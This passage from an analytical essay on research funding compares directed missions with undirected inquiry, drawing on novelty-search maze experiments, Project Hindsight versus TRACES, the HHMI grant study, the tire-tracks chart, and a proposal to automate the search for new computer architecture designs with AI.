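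Polanyi wanted grants to follow "scientific opinion", the overlapping judgements of specialists, towards the most promising people and subjects, rather than support whatever interested each scientist. He admitted that this opinion sometimes suppresses original work, but thought the risk worth taking to keep out cranks. This weakness matters for the cases in computing, because specialists' opinion was against neural networks for much of their history and against learning from reward in the 1970s. Those fields kept going partly because a few officials, such as Harry Klopf at the Air Force and Mel Silverman at CIFAR, funded work that most specialists dismissed.

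Polanyi offered one real test of central guidance. In 1945 the body that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi sat on the chemistry committee, and after a year's work he found its list vague and trivial. The universities seem to have ignored the results. He took this as proof that a central authority cannot improve on the spontaneous growth of science. But the Royal Society's advice came with no funding, whereas Licklider had ARPA's money to hand out and did change what people worked on.

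### Ambitious goals as bad guides

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists at the University of Central Florida, used experiments with search programs to argue against ambitious goals. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) starts from the observation that the steps leading to a distant goal often don't resemble it. For example, someone whose fingers are stuck in a woven finger trap has to push them together to get free, which feels like getting further from freedom. A search that rewards only visible progress will discard such steps.

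They tested this on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest walls and four that gave the rough direction of the goal. The program bred these networks, letting those with the best scores reproduce with random changes, and could try up to 250,000 in a run. Three versions of the program differed only in the score:

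- **Goal-seeking search** gave a robot a higher score the closer it finished to the goal.
- **Novelty search** gave a robot a higher score the further it finished from places where other robots had ended up.
- **Random selection** gave out scores by chance, as a control.

Novelty search scored each robot by the average squared distance from its finishing point to the nearest earlier ones. With two neighbours, for example, a robot that stopped 2 and 4 units from them would score (4 + 16) ÷ 2 = 10, and one that stopped 20 and 30 units away would score 650. The search never rewarded a robot for approaching the goal, though the program checked whether any robot had reached it.

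| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-seeking search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved it | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, a third as many as goal-seeking search needed. The hard maze had dead ends that ran close to the goal, and the goal-seeking robots got stuck in them and did no better than random selection.

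Novelty search depended on the maze's walls, however. With two of them removed, it failed 95 times in 100, because robots could wander off into endless empty space, where every stopping place was new but gave no information about the maze. It also depended on what counted as new. When the program recorded only each robot's final distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because it treated robots in different places as the same if they were equally far from the goal. In later tests on 360 random mazes, novelty search again did best, but all the methods did worse as the route to the goal got longer.

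Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, extended the argument to invention and culture. Nobody who developed jazz and blues was aiming at rock and roll. Some of their evidence came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Visitors arrived at recognizable faces, cars and butterflies, usually by way of pictures that looked nothing like them. In slides on the project, Stanley described an automatic search with a finished picture of a skull as its target. It failed even after 30,000 generations, because the pictures on the way to the skull did not look like a skull.

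The experiments show that a goal can mislead when the score is a poor guide to progress. The robots were scored on straight-line distance. Distance along the corridors would have led them out of the dead ends, but only someone who already knew the maze could have calculated it. Planners of ambitious research are often in the same position. ICOT met its target for logical inferences per second, but that measure was a poor guide to whether anyone would want the machines.

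A very ambitious goal can still be reached if each useful step raises the score. AlphaGo Zero learned only from whether it won or lost, and it became the strongest Go program of its day. It always played opponents of its own strength, so even a slight improvement won it more games. Its search also gave a bonus to moves it had rarely tried.

Novelty search also had a program that instantly recognised success, and funders of blue-sky research have no equivalent. Bernd Brügmann published a Go program based on random games in 1993, but others took more than ten years to see that it was an important step.

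### Missions and demanding customers

Daniel Sarewitz, a science-policy scholar at Arizona State University, argued in the essay *Saving Science* (2016) that Bush had the history wrong. In his account, digital computers, jet aircraft, lasers, satellites and the internet came from tying scientists' creativity to the needs of the Defense Department. The department paid for research over decades, brought researchers definite problems, and bought early products that were too expensive for anyone else. He also argued that practical demands keep science reliable, because a jet engine either works or doesn't, while a field that answers only to its own members can publish unreliable results for years.

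Sarewitz is right that the military paid for much of early computing. SAGE, the air-defence network, fits his account well, since the Air Force had an urgent problem and solving it produced fast computers with display screens. But the military did not always direct the work it funded. Licklider felt little pressure to justify his programme in military terms, and Barto and Sutton had to provide little more than reports for the Air Force money they got through Klopf. Sarewitz can count both projects as military research because the military paid for them, while Bush's followers can count them as free inquiry because the military did not choose the problems.

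Demand did help computing in other ways. Demand from gamers made GPUs fast and cheap, and no ministry had to organise it. Demand can also be missing where planners expect it, as when the army was indifferent to DARPA's land vehicle.

Advocates of missions now try to fix the goal but leave the method open. The economist Mariana Mazzucato's 2018 report for the European Commission, *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union*, recommended missions with a measurable target and a deadline, pursued by many competing projects using different methods. DARPA's desert race fits this description, but the Fifth Generation project does not, because its planners committed to logic programming at the start. Under Mazzucato's rules, ICOT might have dropped logic programming when ordinary processors pulled ahead, though it would still have needed a target that customers cared about.

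### Two counts that reached opposite answers

In the mid-1960s the Pentagon tried to find out whether its spending on research was worthwhile. For Project Hindsight, teams of scientists and engineers traced the research advances that had made 20 weapon systems, including missiles and a transport aircraft, better than their predecessors. Sherwin and Isenson (1967) reported in *Project Hindsight* that about 91% of these advances were in technology and only 9% in science. Nearly all of the science had a practical aim, and only two of the 710 advances came from undirected research.

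The result alarmed supporters of basic science. The National Science Foundation commissioned its own study, which the IIT Research Institute published in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, or TRACES. It traced five civilian innovations and found that most of the research behind them was undirected.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
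| Starting points | 20 weapon systems | 5 innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites and matrix isolation |
| How far back it looked | About 20 years | About 50 years |
| Advances counted | 710 | 341 |
| Share from undirected research | 0.3% | About 70% |

The studies covered different time spans, which explains part of the contradiction. In TRACES, undirected research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and about 90% of it was finished ten years before. Project Hindsight mostly looked back no further than 1945, so it would have missed most of that peak. Sherwin and Isenson accepted that undirected science had been immensely valuable over 50 years or more.

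The two studies also started from different kinds of innovation. Engineers improve a weapon mostly by refining known technology, while the electron microscope depended on new physics. Each study's conclusion suited its sponsor, which doesn't prove bias but is a reason to doubt the choice of examples. Like Comroe's survey of heart medicine, both studies worked backwards from successes, so neither could measure what share of undirected research succeeded.

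How far back a breakthrough is traced also affects the result in computing. Tracing AlphaGo's victory of March 2016 back 20 years, to 1996, would include Monte Carlo tree search, CUDA, AlexNet and Google's TPU, several of which came from companies or from teams with a clear target. It would leave out back-propagation, temporal-difference learning, TD-Gammon and Brügmann's program. A 50-year span would include all of these and sharply raise the share of loosely funded academic work. For the first version of CTSS, however, a 20-year span would reach back almost to the first electronic computers, so a longer one would add little computing research.

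### Longer grants and tolerance for failure

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) addressed a narrower, easier question in *Incentives and Creativity* by comparing biomedical scientists funded under two sets of terms. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, appoints investigators for five years, expects them to change direction when something better turns up, and is lenient at the first review. It gives those it drops time to wind down their work. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for a specified project, usually over three to five years, and renewal depends heavily on results.

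Manso had worked out in theory why such terms might matter. A researcher has to choose between a method known to work and an untried one, much like the gambler in the slot-machine problem behind Monte Carlo tree search. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 30% chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 80% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 10% of the time. Its chance of success on the first attempt is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%.

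If the first attempt works, the researcher continues with the new method, which she now expects to succeed about 64% of the time. If it fails, she goes back to the known method. Averaged over both outcomes, her chance of success in each later round is therefore 0.31 × 0.64 + 0.69 × 0.5, or about 54%.

| Total rounds | Expected successes, known method | Expected successes, trying the new one first |
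|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.21 |

Trying the new method is worthwhile only if a researcher has at least six rounds. It fails the first time in 69% of cases, so if her funder cancels after one failure, she has good reason to avoid it, however long the grant was meant to last.

The researchers followed 73 scientists the institute appointed from 1993 to 1995 and compared them with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They weighted the comparison group so that its earlier record matched that of the appointed scientists. After appointment, the institute's scientists published about 39% more papers than expected and about 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also published about 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their own earlier work. One would expect both more hits and more flops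 from people taking bigger risks. The institute's scientists also moved into new topics more often.

This is the best evidence of the group because it has a comparison and counts failures, but it is not a randomised trial. The institute looks for people about to do their best work, and adjusting for past publications cannot fully remove that advantage. Its scientists also got generous budgets, so the results cannot separate the effect of freedom from that of money.

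The study applies only partly to computing. It covered biologists who were already stars, whereas Barto and Sutton were novices when the Air Force funded them for five undisturbed years. It also measured citations, and even a paper in the top 1% is far short of a change in how people build or use computers. The mechanism does carry over. People can risk a failed attempt when they have time to recover from it, and Barto's account of his years in Massachusetts describes those conditions, though his case had no comparison group.

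### The tire-tracks chart

Computer scientists have their own evidence for public funding, a chart called the "tire tracks" after its parallel bands. Committees first drew it in 1995 and revised it in 2003, 2012 and 2020. The National Academies' 2020 version gives each field of computing a red track for university research (mostly federally funded), a blue one for industrial research and a green one for products. Arrows show ideas and people moving between them. The tracks lead to well-known companies, and from there to industries such as farming and entertainment.

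Many of the chart's arrows run from companies to universities, contrary to the simple picture in which universities discover things and companies sell them. IBM developed virtual machines in the 1960s, Stanford researchers reinvented them in the 1990s for ordinary microprocessors, and the company VMware sold the result. IBM also designed an experimental processor with a small set of simple instructions, which inspired two ARPA-funded university projects. According to the appendix that documents the chart, the National Academies trace the processors in most smartphones to this research. Decades often pass between an early result and a successful product, so a funder who judged projects after five years would have cancelled much of the research on the chart.

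The chart cannot show whether public money caused the successes. The committee chose examples that it thought representative, and it calls the chart incomplete. It left out semiconductor research, without which none of the rest would work. The chart has no tracks for fields that received money and produced little. Red marks both work that funders specified closely and work they left alone, so the chart cannot show whether planning or freedom did better. A company's revenue at the end of a track also cannot be divided among the arrows that lead to it. The summary is large and contains small errors. For example, the appendix dates CTSS to 1959, the year of McCarthy's memo, two years before anyone demonstrated the system.

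The National Academies close by arguing that without federal money there would still be innovation, but much less of it. Nobody has observed such a world, but their economic argument is stronger evidence than the chart. Rivals can use published basic research as easily as the firm that paid for it, so firms have less reason to pay. The history of GPUs fits this quite well. Nvidia spent heavily on CUDA, which ran only on its own chips, while much of the earlier published work on stream processing relied on DARPA and the Department of Energy.

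### Named challenges and smaller grants

The same dispute continues among American computer scientists. In *The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing* (December 2025), Regli, Rajaraman and colleagues called on the field to set itself goals comparable to the Apollo programme or the mapping of the human genome. In their view, a good challenge should be barely feasible, matter to society and have measurable progress. They worry that computing now affects almost everyone, while its consequences become clear only after large investments.

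Regli and colleagues' own history of past attempts to set research challenges is discouraging. In 2002 the Computing Research Association, which represents university departments and industrial laboratories, set five challenges, including "a teacher for every learner". Regli and colleagues concede that most of them had no way to measure success. A second conference in 2003 was more specific, and one of its four goals was to eliminate within ten years the attacks that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. About twenty years later, some of the participants concluded that none of the four goals had been met, although security had improved.

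The search for new challenges has not yet produced one. A task force consulted 36 researchers in 2024, more than 70 leaders at a conference that summer and 40 younger researchers in 2025, but came away with broad themes such as trust and security, which the paper itself calls an anticlimax. The paper also notes that revolutions in computing typically build up over generations and then have effects "not necessarily envisioned at the outset", an observation Polanyi could have used to argue against the search itself.

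In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (November 2026), Allen and Taufer raised the opposite concern, that national priorities may be crowding out everything else. Both had reviewed the grand challenges paper before it came out, and the Computing Community Consortium published both papers. Allen and Taufer ask how exploratory work chosen by individual researchers can survive alongside large programmes, which they do not oppose.

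The figures suggest that research grants are getting harder to win. In the 2025 financial year the National Science Foundation's total funding held steady, but it made about 20% fewer new grants and funded 19% of proposals, down from 26%. Spending at the best-funded computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a year, but hardly changed at the poorer ones. Some of the fall in grants may be due to accounting, because the foundation also began paying for more multi-year grants in full at the start. That would use up a year's budget on fewer projects without making any of them more directed.

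Researchers are also limited by equipment. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. In 2013, Coates and colleagues were able to compete with Google using 12 gaming cards, but no university could do the equivalent now. Freedom to choose a problem is worth less when a researcher can't afford the equipment to work on it. Neither paper measures how the two ways of spending money compare, and the studies of the 1960s and of biomedical grants can't settle that question.

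### Automated search for the next paradigm

In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, Sankaralingam (2026), a researcher at Nvidia, proposes handing the search for new computer designs to AI systems, arguing that they are more likely than people to find paradigm shifts. He estimates that a company seriously considers only 50 to 100 fundamentally different designs per generation of chips. He also notes that past shifts came from carrying an idea between fields. Nvidia's way of running threads in groups, for example, grew out of graphics. Few engineers know many fields well, but language models are trained on text about most of them.

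He supports this with an example of an opportunity that people missed. A chip that runs a language model first reads the user's whole prompt, which is limited by arithmetic, and then produces the answer piece by piece, which is limited by memory. Separate hardware for the two stages can give 1.8 to 2.5 times the throughput, but for years the industry kept selling one kind of chip for both. The example shows that human designers overlook things, but it doesn't show that a machine would have noticed the opportunity, which people pointed out.

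His main experiment used 95 recent papers on computer design. One language model read the first three pages of each and wrote down the problem without the solution. A second model proposed five solutions to each problem, and a third compared those solutions with the full paper.

| Outcome of 475 attempts | Number |
|---|---|
| Same mechanism as the published paper | 232 |
| A different mechanism that the judging model considered viable | 239 |
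| Flawed | 2 |

The result is impressive because specialists had worked on these problems for months, and each proposal took 10 to 20 minutes. But the paper's totals are carelessly reported. The table accounts for 473 attempts, while elsewhere the paper describes 165, with a 32% rate of exact matches. Another language model decided which designs were viable. The results section contains no comparison to support the introduction's claim of designs two to three times better than human ones.

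The larger difficulty is that Sankaralingam's experiment took its problems from published papers, so researchers had already chosen them. He argues that solutions are now easy to produce and that choosing the right problem is the scarce skill. His system can also invent new problems by asking what would go wrong after a fix or whether the question was worth asking, but he does not report whether any of those problems turned out to matter.

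AI systems have achieved a great deal on well-defined problems. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve found new ways to multiply matrices, and other systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics. Sankaralingam describes an AI agent that produced a complete processor design from a short requirements document in 12 hours. In each case, people set the task and could check the answer. AlphaGo, which Sankaralingam cites as proof that machines discover paradigm shifts, also had fixed rules and a clear winner at the end of every game.

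His plan for a weekly cycle has the same problem as the maze. It starts with 10,000 candidate designs, and successive stages cut them to 2,000, 500, 100, 20 and 5, until one or two move towards production. A design passes the second stage only if every member of a panel of simulated experts approves it. That should catch many bad ideas, but it would also tend to remove designs that look poor by current standards and would lead to better ones. Scoring designs on today's programs has a similar bias, which made neural networks look unpromising on the CPUs of the 1990s. Lehman and Stanley's results suggest reserving some places for designs chosen only because they are different, as long as they stay within the limits of physics and cost.

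To his credit, Sankaralingam makes predictions that can fail. He gives a 65% chance that within two years a paper will describe a system that takes a new idea to a chip design ready for manufacture, with people setting only the goals and constraints. Researchers could test his claim about paradigm shifts more fairly, and start sooner, by training a model only on material written before a certain date, letting it choose its own problems, and seeing whether it proposes any of the changes that came afterwards. Present models were trained on text about GPUs, TPUs and later developments, so nobody can tell whether their explanations of such shifts reflect foresight or memory. Evidence of a future shift would be chips that outperform the best human designs on real work, followed by other engineers basing their own designs on the new approach.
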